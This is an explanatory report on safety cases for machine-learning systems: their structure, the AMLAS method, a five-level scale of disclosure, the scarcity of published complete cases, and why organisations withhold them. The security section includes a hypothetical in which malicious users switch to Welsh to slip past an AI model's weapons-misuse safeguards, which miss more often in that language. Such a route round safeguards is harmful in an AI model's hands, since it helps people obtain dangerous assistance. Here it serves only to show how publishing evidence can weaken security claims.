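# Why complete safety cases for AI-enabled systems are rarely published, and how they can be shared for reuse

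## What a safety case contains and what publishing it in full means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for systems whose failure could hurt or kill people. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, air-traffic control and medical devices among the industries whose standards or regulations require one. Researchers now also write them for systems that contain machine learning (ML), such as cars that recognise road signs or software that recommends drug doses in intensive care.

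A safety case, like a case in court, is what one side puts together to persuade a sceptical audience. The UK Ministry of Defence makes persuasion part of its definition. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's procedure for the equipment it buys, calls for an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The audience can include developers, operators, regulators and members of the public whom the system could affect, according to *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK professional network. A safety case is one type of assurance case, which is the same kind of argument for any property, such as security.

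If a member of the public asks for a self-driving car's safety case, the maker could send a diagram, a forty-page summary or several hundred gigabytes of images, and call any of these the safety case. Which of them actually is one depends on what a safety case contains.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts: claims, an argument and evidence. Claims are true-or-false statements about the system. The argument breaks large claims that nobody could test directly into smaller, testable ones and connects these to the evidence that supports them. That evidence consists of test results, analyses, inspection records, operating history and, as ASEMS allows, expert judgement.

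Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language defined in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" explains how the author splits a goal into sub-goals, and a "solution" refers to a piece of evidence. The diagram can also show context (where the claim applies), assumptions (what the author takes as true without proof) and justifications (why a step is reasonable).

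Here is a small invented example. A hospital runs a battery-powered cart that carries linen, and a neural network watches the cart's camera for people. Written out in words, the diagram would read:

- Goal 1: The cart does not hit people in the corridors of Building A.
  - Context: The corridors are flat and lit, and the cart drives at 1 metre per second or less.
  - Assumption: Nobody steps out of a doorway less than 1 metre ahead of the cart.
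  - Strategy: Argue over the two ways in which the cart could hit someone in its path: the camera system misses the person, or the brakes act too late.
    - Goal 2: The detector finds a person within 4 metres in at least 99% of camera frames.
      - Justification: The cart needs 3 seconds to close the distance from 4 metres to 1 metre. At ten frames per second, the detector gets about thirty chances.
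      - Solution: Test report. In 5,000 corridor images with a person within 4 metres, the detector found the person in 4,972 (99.4%).
    - Goal 3: The cart stops within 1 metre of the brake command.
      - Solution: Brake test record. In 200 stops, the longest took 0.7 metres.

The case looks finished because every branch ends in a record that somebody could ask to see, but the justification under Goal 2 is weak. Misses are not independent, because a person whom the detector misses in one frame looks almost the same a tenth of a second later. Thirty misses in a row are therefore more likely than the 10⁻⁶⁰ probability they would have if each were an independent 1% chance.

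So it matters who is in the 28 images the detector got wrong. Say 60 of the 5,000 images show people in wheelchairs, and 25 of the 28 misses are among those 60. Then a detector used in a hospital would find wheelchair users only 58% of the time (35 out of 60). The test report, including its overall figure of 99.4%, would still be accurate. A reader would need the images and the detector to find the problem, and with them could find it in an afternoon.

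### The case, its report and its pattern

Two other documents are often mistaken for the safety case. One is the safety case report. In ASEMS, the case is the argument with its whole body of evidence, while the report summarises the case and records progress against the safety programme. The evidence need not be kept in one place, as long as people can trace it. A project has one case, which grows over the system's life, and issues a series of reports from it, for instance before user trials and again before the equipment enters service. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group similarly describes the assurance case report as a concise summary that directs the reader to the full material. An outsider who receives only the report can't open the documents it refers to.

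A safety case grows during a project, so a published case shows only one version, which may be unfinished. Early in a project, authors include claims they have no evidence for yet, to show how they plan to support them. The working group accepts this practice but warns that such claims become self-fulfilling prophecies unless someone reviews them critically. Readers of a published case therefore need to know which version it is and which branches of the argument still lacked evidence.

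An argument pattern, a reusable argument structure with blanks, can also be mistaken for a safety case. GSN marks the blanks with curly brackets. A typical top goal in Paterson and colleagues' paper is that "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". A developer begins to turn the pattern into a case by filling the blank with "the person detector" and attaching the list of requirements and the description of Building A. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, and authors have published collections of them. They can also mislead. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous, and give this as a reason to write patterns down explicitly instead of copying from an old case. A pattern contains no facts about any system, so even a flawless pattern doesn't show that any system built with it is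 safe.

### What machine learning adds

An ML component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines the component as the trained model together with the hardware and software it runs on.

A reviewer can check ordinary software against a specification of what it should do. In ML, example data largely replace that specification. For instance, developers collect pictures of pedestrians instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like, so anything missing from the pictures is also missing from the specification. Hawkins and colleagues describe a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure that was reported to be very accurate, but men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data. A data requirement on gender balance would have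 caught this, and so would a reader with access to the data set.

Labels matter just as much. In a study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model for reading retinal images made 30% fewer errors, in relative terms, when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication than when the same specialists decided them by majority vote. Much of a model's measured quality can therefore depend on how people labelled the images, and "experts labelled the data" could describe either procedure.

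Model selection is also part of the evidence. Training yields many candidate models, and several may meet every requirement but fail in different ways. One may miss more people, for example, while another more often brakes for nothing, so choosing between them is a safety decision. A score on test images is evidence of how the model will perform in new situations only if the developers did not tune the model on those images, and a reader cannot tell from the score whether they did. A reader who wants to check the safety case of an ML component therefore needs more than documents.

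### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for building the safety case of an ML component, gives the fullest available list of what such a case must contain. Its six stages run alongside development. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern with what that stage produced, and the six completed arguments and their evidence make up the component's safety case. The team can return to earlier stages, for example to collect more data or rewrite a requirement after a failed test. Paterson and colleagues walk through the stages using an illustrative stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

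In Stage 1, the team sets the scope by working out which of the whole vehicle's safety requirements fall on the component. The team also describes the surroundings, which for driving systems usually means defining an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system has to work, such as road type, light and speed. The stop-sign detector must detect any stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. These three requirements don't refer to machine learning and could also be applied to a human lookout.

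Stage 2 turns these into requirements on the model. Here, the three original requirements are replaced by a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its finds are real and how well its boxes fit. The model must also reach 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare and so on. This translation is probably the weakest step in the argument, because the average can be high enough even when one of the three original requirements isn't met. Paterson and colleagues say that the developers still have to show that meeting the threshold ensures all three are met. The new requirements are then checked against the original ones by domain experts or in simulation.

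In Stage 3, the team uses the ML requirements to write data requirements under four headings (relevance, completeness, accuracy, balance). It then assembles separate datasets for training the model (development data), comparing candidates (internal test data) and the final examination (verification data). In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the team must remove signs that British roads don't have. It also finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. The team logs these decisions. For most practical systems, the data can't cover every combination of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations for a detector that must handle 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction.

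In stage 4, the developers train candidate models on the development data, try them on the internal test data and select one. The outputs are the model, the test results and a log of the reasons for each choice.

Stage 5 verifies the chosen model using data that the developers must not have seen. The people who gather this data look for hard but realistic cases that might break the model, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. They add formal proofs about the model's behaviour where these are mathematically possible. The stage produces verification results and a log that explains, among other things, how the team kept the data from the developers.

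In stage 6, the team puts the model into the real system and tests it there. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights at lower precision. The model in the car is therefore slightly different from the one that passed stage 5, so the team has to run the tests again.

An artefact is a document, data set, model, log or test result on which a safety case relies. The 2021 version of AMLAS lists these artefacts:

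| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Artefacts new at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of environment, system and ML component; blank pattern | Safety requirements for the component; scoping argument | 7 |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the component; blank pattern | ML safety requirements; validation results; requirements argument | 4 |
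| 3. Data | ML safety requirements; blank pattern | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; data generation log; validation results; data argument | 9 |
| 4. Learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data; blank pattern | Model; development log; internal test results; learning argument | 5 |
| 5. Verification | ML safety requirements; verification data; model; blank pattern | Verification results; verification log; verification argument | 4 |
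| 6. Deployment | System safety requirements; descriptions of environment and system; model; operational scenarios; blank pattern | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results; deployment argument | 5 |

That makes 34. Six are blank patterns, six are filled-in arguments, three are data sets, one is the model, and the other 18 are requirements, descriptions, logs and results. An organisation could publish 30 of the 34, everything except the data and the model, and no outsider could rerun a single test of the model. (The 2025 version reworks stage 6 around deployment assumptions and comes to 36 artefacts. The figure of 34 belongs to the 2021 text.)

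### Five levels of disclosure

Organisations may release anything from a method to a working system. This report sorts releases into five levels according to what someone outside the organisation receives. The levels are a working scale and are not part of any standard.

1. A method or framework. AMLAS itself is an example. The reader can judge whether the steps are sensible and whether something is missing from them, but learns nothing about any particular system.

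2. A pattern or template. The reader can check the reasoning in the abstract: if someone filled every blank truthfully, would the top claim follow? For the hospital cart, a reader could notice at this level that the pattern has no branch for what happens after the cart goes into service.

3. A filled-in argument, whole or in part, without its evidence. Now there are facts to argue with. The reader sees the 99% threshold, the speed limit and the assumption about doorways, and can object that people in hospitals step out of doorways all the time. This is often where the most useful criticism starts, since a bad assumption needs no data to expose it. Whether the test report exists, and what is in it, the reader has to take on trust.

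4. The argument with its evidence documents. The reader can open the test report and check that 4,972 out of 5,000 is what the claim needs, that the images came from Building A, and that the tested version of the detector is the one in the cart. The measurements themselves remain on trust. If the report has no separate figure for wheelchair users, the reader can ask for one but cannot work it out.

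5. The argument, the evidence, the data, the model and a system that runs. The reader can repeat the tests, correct labels, split the results by group, try new images, or change the system and see which claims survive.

An open model released without a safety argument does not belong on this scale, however much of it is public. Anyone can run it, but its makers have not claimed that it is safe for any use, so there is no safety claim to check.

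Even at level 5, readers have to take some claims on trust. One is that the verification data is independent. The only evidence the release can include that the developers never looked at the images is a log, which readers can't verify. Another is that the images resemble the place where the system will run, which someone would have to visit the corridors to check.

### Complete for what?

From here on, a complete safety case is one in which a reader can trace every claim, within a stated scope, to evidence they can inspect. Level 4 may be enough for the cart's brakes, but an ML component needs level 5 because the claims about it depend partly on the data and the model.

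A safety case supports its claim only within a stated scope. AMLAS covers only the ML component. Its first pattern explicitly assumes that the engineers of the wider system identified the right safety requirements for the component, which has to be proved in the safety case for the whole system. If those engineers overlooked a hazard, the system can still be dangerous even when the component's case has no faults. ASEMS addresses this with a hierarchy, in which the safety case for each sub-system must be consistent with the case for the system that contains it. Publishing the case for one level doesn't make the cases for the other levels public.

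A team could produce all 34 artefacts and still have gaps in its safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues leave some claims in their own patterns undeveloped, including the claim that the test platform is close enough to the real one. They also note that a complete case would need argument and evidence about how the component behaves in operation, and they refer the reader elsewhere for this.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the safety case it shares as complete and states the limits in the same sentence. The case covers the ML component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking demonstrator that runs in a simulator, for a deliberately minimal ODD. Without such limits beside the word "complete", a reader can't tell what has been left out.

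## How few complete safety cases are public

Researchers at York University in Toronto have twice searched for complete safety cases to study and reuse. They found few or none, and later built their own. This is reasonable evidence that complete cases are scarce, but neither search produced a count. (AMLAS comes from the University of York in England, not York University.)

### Two searches

*Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, a master's thesis (Sivakumar, 2024), surveys ten years of research on safety cases for all kinds of systems, with or without AI. A first query for "safety case" or "safety assurance case" returned 865 references but missed relevant papers, so Sivakumar added phrases such as "safety argument" and "safety compliance" and searched five databases, including Scopus and Google Scholar. This search returned 6,765 records,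 of which 4,709 remained after duplicates were removed. Screening by title, then abstract, then full text cut these to 941, 373 and 224 studies, all from 2012 to 2022.

The survey is bibliometric, so its results cover how many papers appeared each year, where they appeared, who wrote them, which keywords they used and how often they were cited. Sivakumar does not say how many of the 224 papers contain a full safety case. The conclusion that researchers have access to very few complete cases, or "only a handful", is an incidental observation. It carries some weight because it comes from someone who sifted several hundred papers, but "a handful" could mean three or twelve.

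The selection rules also made full cases harder to find. A study had to be peer-reviewed and propose a technique for creating, assessing, reusing or maintaining safety cases. Sivakumar left out theses, books and any paywalled work that the authors would not share. These rules would have excluded a safety case published without a new technique, one posted on an air-traffic agency's website, and Sivakumar's own, which is in a thesis.

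The survey covers academic papers about methods, which have little room for a full safety case. Sivakumar, citing earlier research, reports that the safety case for an air-traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents. Judging by their titles, nearly all of the 15 most cited studies in the survey present a tool, a pattern, a method or a way of measuring confidence. Only one, on industrial experience of building a safety case under the car-safety standard ISO 26262, appears to be about a particular case.

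In the second, narrower search, for *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) looked for assurance cases together with the patterns that their developers had filled in to make them. They started with 92 studies of assurance case patterns, published over two decades, and kept five, which gave them five cases and six patterns because one case combined two patterns. They describe all five cases as partial and explain that full ones are large and often confidential. They also wrote to some of the developers, which was "usually fruitless", but they don't say how many they contacted or what the replies were.

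A failed attempt to obtain full cases is stronger evidence than a remark in a survey. But the 92 studies may contain more than five usable cases, because Odu and colleagues also chose their examples to cover different fields and could not use even a complete case without its pattern.

The five arguments that Odu and colleagues obtained are small, with between 23 and 27 GSN elements each. The argument for the invented hospital cart has nine. One of the five is a security case for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The paper it came from had only part of the pattern filled in, to save space, so Odu and colleagues completed the rest by writing "ACAS Xu" wherever the pattern had "System". In another, for the underwater robot BlueROV2, the developers had developed only one of three parallel branches.

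The five cases also differ in what they are meant to show. Those for ACAS Xu and an instant-messaging server are about security, while those for BlueROV2 and a pump that delivers pain medication are about safety. The fifth is for a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease, the only one of the five systems that Odu and colleagues describe as containing machine learning. This case is meant to show that people can interpret the system well enough, not that it is safe. The search therefore found no safety case for an ML component, not even a partial one.

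Alvine Boaye Belle supervised Sivakumar's thesis and is the second author of Odu and colleagues' paper, so the two searches come from one research group and are not independent. The findings are probably still broadly right, because the group had every reason to find full cases. Downloading a suitable one would have been much less work than building one by hand.

### Published cases for machine learning

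Sivakumar built a safety case for the QCar, Quanser's scale-model car for teaching and research. Yuan and colleagues had trained a controller for it with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The controller takes the car across a four-way junction without traffic lights while up to three other cars cross. The other cars always go straight, at one of five speeds between 0.3 and 1.5 metres per second, and drive either cautiously or aggressively. The cars drive indoors, with no other obstacles.

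Sivakumar began the safety case after the controller was finished. A hazard analysis, which Sivakumar put online as a spreadsheet, led to two safety goals: the car must not collide with other vehicles, and it must not accelerate unintentionally. Sivakumar then applied stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS (scoping, requirements and deployment), producing ten artefacts and three arguments, compared with 34 items in all of AMLAS. Sivakumar presents the result as a complete safety case.

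Sivakumar left out the three middle stages, on data, learning and verification, because the controller had already been trained and tested. Without them, a reader of this case learns very little about the controller's training history. The artefact labelled "ML model" is a one-sentence description of the algorithm, which nobody can run.

The evidence is also thin where it matters most, on the requirement that the car avoid collisions at least 96% of the time. To support this requirement, Sivakumar cites Yuan and colleagues' hardware results, describing them as four scenarios in which all the cars crossed safely. If Yuan and colleagues ran each scenario once, that is four crossings. A car with a 20% chance of crashing on each crossing would still complete four without a collision about 41% of the time. Supporting a 96% success rate with 95% confidence would take 74 crossings in a row without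 a collision.

The requirements also don't address the safety goal about unintended acceleration. Sivakumar treats both goals as ways of avoiding a collision. A reader can notice this omission from the argument alone, so the QCar case is a good example of how level 3 on the scale of disclosure (a filled-in argument without its evidence) can be useful. The hazard spreadsheet is a level 4 document, but most of the case is at level 3.

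A second student in the same group applied a similar approach to a much larger system. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, 2024), a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, contains a safety case for part of Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. The part it covers predicts where other road users will go. The thesis also uses AMLAS stages 1, 2 and 6, and it prints both the pattern and the filled-in argument, so readers can see what changed. This is level 3 as well. Apollo's open code gives readers more to work with than the QCar case does, but it doesn't make up for the missing arguments about data, training and verification.

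### A case with test results but no argument

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) works through the middle stages that the two theses skipped. Its method, AMLAS-RL, adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, which usually has no fixed set of training data. Stage 3 therefore produces three plans instead of three data sets: one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification by a separate team.

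The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones. The developers tested the trained vehicle in 1,000 trials with everything placed at random. The verification team ran 500 more of these random trials, then 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The team also used the results of 5,000 trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour, then used model checking to calculate how often each outcome should occur.

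| Requirement | Developers' tests | Verification, random start | Verification, start near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones (results are averages) | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

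Imrie and colleagues report that the vehicle failed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle, and they advise going back to stage 3. They describe what stage 6 would involve but don't carry it out, because the vehicle wasn't ready.

Numbers like these let an outsider check some of the results. The 60.2% result passes the first requirement very narrowly, and with 1,000 trials its margin of error is about three percentage points, so the true rate could well be below 60%. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones, but the results are averages, and many missions could have gone over 20 timesteps even though the average was 15.5. The third row also seems to contain an error, because 7.56% of 1,000 trials would be 75.6 collisions, which is not a whole number.

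The formulas for the model checking contain another slip. The codes for "hit the obstacle" and "reached the goal" are swapped, so the printed formula for the first requirement is met only if the chance of hitting the obstacle is at least 60%. This is probably a typing error in the paper, because the results make sense only with the codes swapped back, but confirming it would require the file that the team gave to the model-checking software.

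Imrie and colleagues provide requirements, plans, test results and a code repository with details of the model, but for reasons of space they leave out the filled-in arguments that should connect these. The example is therefore hard to place on the scale. It includes more evidence than either Toronto thesis, but as a safety case it stays at level 1 (a method).

### Public cases for systems without AI

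Air-traffic bodies have published safety cases for changes to real operations. In the doctoral thesis *Assurance Case Templates* (McMaster University), Chowdhury (2021) used two of them to try out a set of review criteria.

The first is a preliminary safety case from EUROCONTROL, the European air-navigation organisation, for a system in which aircraft broadcast information that helps controllers manage traffic on the ground at airports. The top claim, that this use of the broadcasts will be acceptably safe, has five sub-claims. EUROCONTROL developed two and left the other three to local airport authorities. The document lists hazards, assumptions and safety requirements but contains no evidence, because the case was still at an early stage.

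Chowdhury could still criticise the case. The hazard list came from brainstorming sessions with experts, but EUROCONTROL explained neither who they were nor why it had not used an established method of hazard analysis. Chowdhury also found little or no rigour in the argument, because EUROCONTROL split most claims into sub-claims without explaining why the sub-claims together would be enough. But with no evidence to examine, Chowdhury could not judge how much confidence the case deserved.

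The second case supports a plan to halve the vertical distance between aircraft, from 600 to 300 metres, at high cruising altitudes over Africa and the Indian Ocean. Readers can trace the evidence in this case because the diagram gives a section number in the same document for each piece. For example, a claim that the people who developed a performance specification were competent leads to a section on their experience. Chowdhury found no acceptance criteria, though, so a reader can find the evidence but can't tell how good it had to be. A section that describes an analysis also gives the reader less than the analysis itself, so this case falls somewhere between levels 3 and 4.

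The table puts these cases together with the five that Odu and colleagues collected and with SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system.

| System | Source | What the case is about | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With machine learning** | | | |
| SMIRK emergency braking, in a simulator | Borg and colleagues | Safety of the ML component | 5 |
| QCar model car | Sivakumar | Safety of the controller | 3, with one document at level 4 |
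| Baidu Apollo, trajectory prediction | Odu | Safety of the component | 3 |
| Simulated delivery vehicle | Imrie and colleagues | Safety of the controller | 1, plus test results |
| DeepMind eye-disease system | Odu and colleagues | Interpretability | 3 |
| **Without machine learning, or not described as having it** | | | |
| ACAS Xu, for drones | Odu and colleagues | Security | 3, in part |
| BlueROV2 underwater robot | Odu and colleagues | Safety | 3, in part |
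| Pain-medication pump | Odu and colleagues | Safety | 3, in part |
| Instant-messaging server | Odu and colleagues | Security | 3, in part |
| Aircraft broadcasts at airports | Chowdhury | Safety | 3, in part |
| Reduced vertical separation | Chowdhury | Safety | Between 3 and 4 |

These examples are not a complete survey. They include no spacecraft, for instance, but that is not evidence about what space agencies publish.

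The cases without AI aren't much more complete than the others, so machine learning can't be the only reason full cases are scarce. The two groups differ more in who published the cases and for what purpose. The two air-traffic cases are about changes to real operations, and EUROCONTROL published one of them itself. Of the machine-learning cases, three cover a demonstrator, a model car and a simulation, and researchers wrote the other two about other organisations' systems. None is a safety case that a company published for its own product.

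### What authors mean by "complete"

Any count would depend on the definition of "complete", which varies between papers. Borg and colleagues call SMIRK's safety case complete because it covers every stage of AMLAS. Sivakumar accepts three of the six stages if the other three don't seem to apply. Odu and colleagues use the word for a pattern with every blank filled in, as when they filled in the rest of the ACAS Xu argument.

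Papers also repeat the label from other papers. Imrie and colleagues call the QCar case complete, then note two sentences later that it applies only three stages of AMLAS. Anyone counting complete cases by searching for the phrase would include the QCar case, but requiring evidence for every claim would exclude it and nearly everything else in the table.

Claims to be first have a similar weakness, because they depend on the search behind them. Sivakumar, for example, describes SMIRK as the first complete application of AMLAS by anyone other than its original authors. But a safety case in a regulator's archive or on a company's website may not appear in a research database. Sivakumar's search also ends with 2022, and Odu's analysis of the literature on patterns ends in October 2023, so neither would have found the AMLAS-RL example.

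Someone could still count the complete public safety cases, at least in the academic literature. Sivakumar lists all 224 studies in an appendix, and a small team could read each one, grade how much it discloses, and publish the grades.

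## Why organisations withhold them: confidentiality, security and liability

Researchers who can't get full safety cases usually explain why in a sentence or two. Sivakumar writes that open access could expose a system's architecture to competitors or attackers, and that a case takes a great deal of labour. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, mention intellectual property and residual risks, which remain after every safety measure is in place. Neither work supports its explanation with data.

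Confidentiality, security and liability are plausible reasons for withholding safety cases, but hardly anyone has asked organisations why they do it. Diemert and colleagues list six interview and questionnaire studies, including their own, of people who work with assurance cases. These studies were published between 2008 and 2024 and had 152 participants in total, assuming nobody took part twice. None focused on why cases stay private. The closest evidence comes from interviews about crash data, interviews about security cases at a truck maker, and the SMIRK team's account of its dealings with industrial partners.

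### Confidentiality

A complete safety case would show competitors in detail how a company works. They could read about the architecture and suppliers in the system description and about test methods in the verification log. They would also get data sets that took the company time and money to collect. The development log may be worth even more to them, because it records what the team tried and rejected.

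Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied a similar kind of secrecy in *My Precious Crash Data*. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations that work on self-driving vehicles, and asked about records of crashes and near-crashes. All twelve saw benefits in sharing such records, and one complained that self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area collect the same data over and over. But most were unwilling to make their own company's records public because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

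According to the interviewees, outsiders could learn at least four things from the records: how a company defines safety, how it builds its ML infrastructure, where its vehicles are most likely to fail, and where liability could pass from one party to another. One interviewee's team searched its data for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist usually ends up there after a serious collision. A company could reveal this kind of knowledge in a safety case without publishing any images. Under AMLAS, the team writes down its data requirements, and a single requirement for images of people lying on the road would be enough to reveal the idea.

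Confidentiality can be a reason to withhold documents as well as data, but it doesn't justify withholding everything. Any competitor already knows that a self-driving car might fail to detect a pedestrian. A company reveals no secrets by listing that hazard, or by stating the speeds and weather in which the car is meant to drive. It has better reason to withhold the data, the model, the development log and any data requirements it discovered through experience.

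The interviewees didn't consider the privacy of the people in the images a key barrier, since most of them already blur faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be just an excuse if companies cite it.

These interviews are good evidence of the attitudes of people who handle the data, but weaker evidence of how companies make decisions, because Sandhaus and colleagues found the twelve interviewees through their own professional networks and spoke mainly to engineers and researchers, not to the executives and lawyers who would have to approve a release. They also asked about crash data, not safety cases.

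The company that makes a product often can't decide alone whether to publish its safety case. Törner and Öhman (2008), in *Automotive Safety Case*, interviewed staff at three vehicle makers before safety cases became standard in the car industry. According to Diemert and colleagues' summary, the interviewees worried that suppliers would refuse to share technical details even with the manufacturer that needed them for its safety case. Mohamad (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems*, suggests that suppliers could keep their evidence in a "black box" and attach information about it, such as whether it is still valid. If a manufacturer published that information, readers would know that a supplier's test exists but would have to take its results on trust.

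Secrecy may also encourage safety work, because a company that pays to discover rare dangers might spend less if its competitors got the results for free. Sandhaus and colleagues cite Volvo as a counterexample because it let other manufacturers use its seat-belt patent, reportedly saving millions of lives. But patents are public, so Volvo gave up its exclusive rights without revealing a secret.

Sandhaus and colleagues propose shared virtual platforms where companies would share crash-prone road scenarios but keep their models private. This could also work for safety cases, since test scenarios are among their artefacts. But it would not satisfy a company that considers its choice of scenarios the valuable part.

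### Security

A safety case can help an attacker because it has to record how the system can fail. SMIRK, for example, has a "safety cage", a check that rejects objects unlike those in the training data. In their log of erroneous behaviour, Borg and colleagues report that the check couldn't reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so they use it only for objects at least 10 metres away. Someone trying to make the car brake hard for no reason would learn from this to try objects closer than that.

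In practice the attacker would gain very little. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and someone standing that close to a real car could make it brake by stepping into the road. More generally, a braking system fails mostly because of its surroundings, such as darkness, fog or a half-hidden pedestrian, and publishing a report doesn't make those conditions more common. Borg and colleagues followed ISO 21448, a car-safety standard that covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. They therefore never claimed that SMIRK could withstand an attacker, and publishing the case doesn't undermine their claims.

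Publishing the evidence for a safety claim matters much more when the claim is about people who are trying to defeat the system, because they can use the evidence to find weaknesses. Suppose an AI company claims that its model's safeguards stop at least 98% of malicious requests for help with building weapons. In tests, the safeguards miss 1% of such requests in English and 10% of those in Welsh. If 1% of malicious users write in Welsh and the rest in English, the overall miss rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 1.1%, so the claim is true. But if the company publishes its test results by language, malicious users can switch to Welsh, using translation software if necessary. If they all do, the miss rate rises to 10% and the claim becomes false, even though the model hasn't changed.

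The overall miss rate is an average of the miss rates under different conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs. For a braking system, those weights depend on weather and traffic, but for safeguards against misuse they depend on what attackers choose to do. The company in the example could instead have assumed well-informed attackers from the start and claimed only that its safeguards stop 90% of requests, which would still be true after publication. If a claim holds only while the evidence is secret, the safety case should list that secrecy as an assumption.

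A vehicle can need both kinds of case. Two managers Mohamad interviewed at the truck maker said that people used to trust the cab's physical shell to protect the equipment inside, but that this equipment now connects to the outside world. Someone who read about a weakness in that connection might be able to attack many trucks at once, from anywhere.

Even a security case has parts that are of little use to an attacker. *Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2021) gives a small example in which test results support the claim that a product encrypts private data as required. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the claim but might learn a lot from a failed test. Researchers have already published security arguments without harmful detail, including two of the cases that Odu and colleagues collected.

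The need for secrecy also depends on whether the organisation has fixed the weakness. Participants in a workshop at the truck maker described an "action owner" who would use the security case to agree with a "risk owner" on how to update the product. These two would be well placed to judge when the details are safe to publish. They may have to wait a long time if the weakness is in a trained model, because retraining can fix one weakness and create another.

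### Liability

No system is perfectly safe, so every safety case includes residual risks that somebody has accepted. If the hospital cart from the earlier example injured a wheelchair user, the victim's lawyer would want to see the test results for wheelchair users and the name of the manager who approved the cart despite those results.

Diemert and colleagues report that Törner and Öhman's interviewees had product liability concerns about introducing safety cases, not about publishing them. The most direct testimony comes from one senior legal counsel at the truck maker in Mohamad's study. The company had already faced lawsuits over accidents that claimants blamed on malfunctioning features. The counsel expected the company to use a security case as evidence in court, and warned that its opponents could then search it for holes and errors. Even so, when Mohamad's team asked ten security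 experts to rank thirteen possible uses of a security case, defending the company in court was among the top five.

The counsel advised the company to make sure that the argument and evidence in its security cases were complete, and didn't conclude that it should avoid writing them. If the company wrote one only after a lawsuit began, people would ask why it hadn't done so during development, and the evidence would be harder to find.

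This testimony weakens the liability argument for secrecy. Opponents can read a security case once the company relies on it in court, so keeping it from the public beforehand protects the company less than it may seem. Secrecy still helps the company in one way, because people are less likely to sue over a recorded risk they don't know about. But the people exposed to the risk have no reason to accept that as a justification.

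### What happened to SMIRK's partners

SMIRK's industrial partners were very worried about liability, even though the system brakes only for simulated pedestrians and other conditions also favoured openness. The collaboration had begun in 2016, industry and public funders had paid equal shares, and the partners worked in Sweden, which has a reputation for particularly good relations between companies and software researchers.

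Borg and colleagues nevertheless found the companies "highly reluctant" to put their names anywhere that could suggest any liability. They warn that legal discussions can stall a research project completely. If so, each partner's lawyers have something close to a veto, so the most cautious company can set the terms for all the partners.

The team decided that the only reasonable option was to remove most of the record of what each partner had contributed. It also added disclaimers stating that SMIRK is only for simulators and that users take on all responsibility and risk. The paper includes a footnote saying that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

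Semcon, Infotiv, QRTECH and Combitech still appear on the paper's first page as employers of co-authors. Readers can also follow changes to the documents in the public code repository, but for the most part they can't see which company did what.

Borg and colleagues accept that this compromise threatens the validity of their work. They don't explain how, but the problem is clearest where the evidence depends on people's judgement. Representatives of the partner organisations formally inspected the specifications for SMIRK's requirements and data, each from a perspective suited to their expertise, and the results became part of the safety evidence. A reader who doesn't know who the inspectors were can't tell how much they knew about pedestrian detection or whether they were judging their own colleagues' work. Chowdhury criticised EUROCONTROL's hazard list for a similar omission.

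The team could have told readers more without naming anyone. For example, it could have said that an inspector had ten years' experience and worked for a company that didn't help build the detector. That would answer most of a reader's questions, although with so few companies involved, insiders could probably guess who the inspector was.

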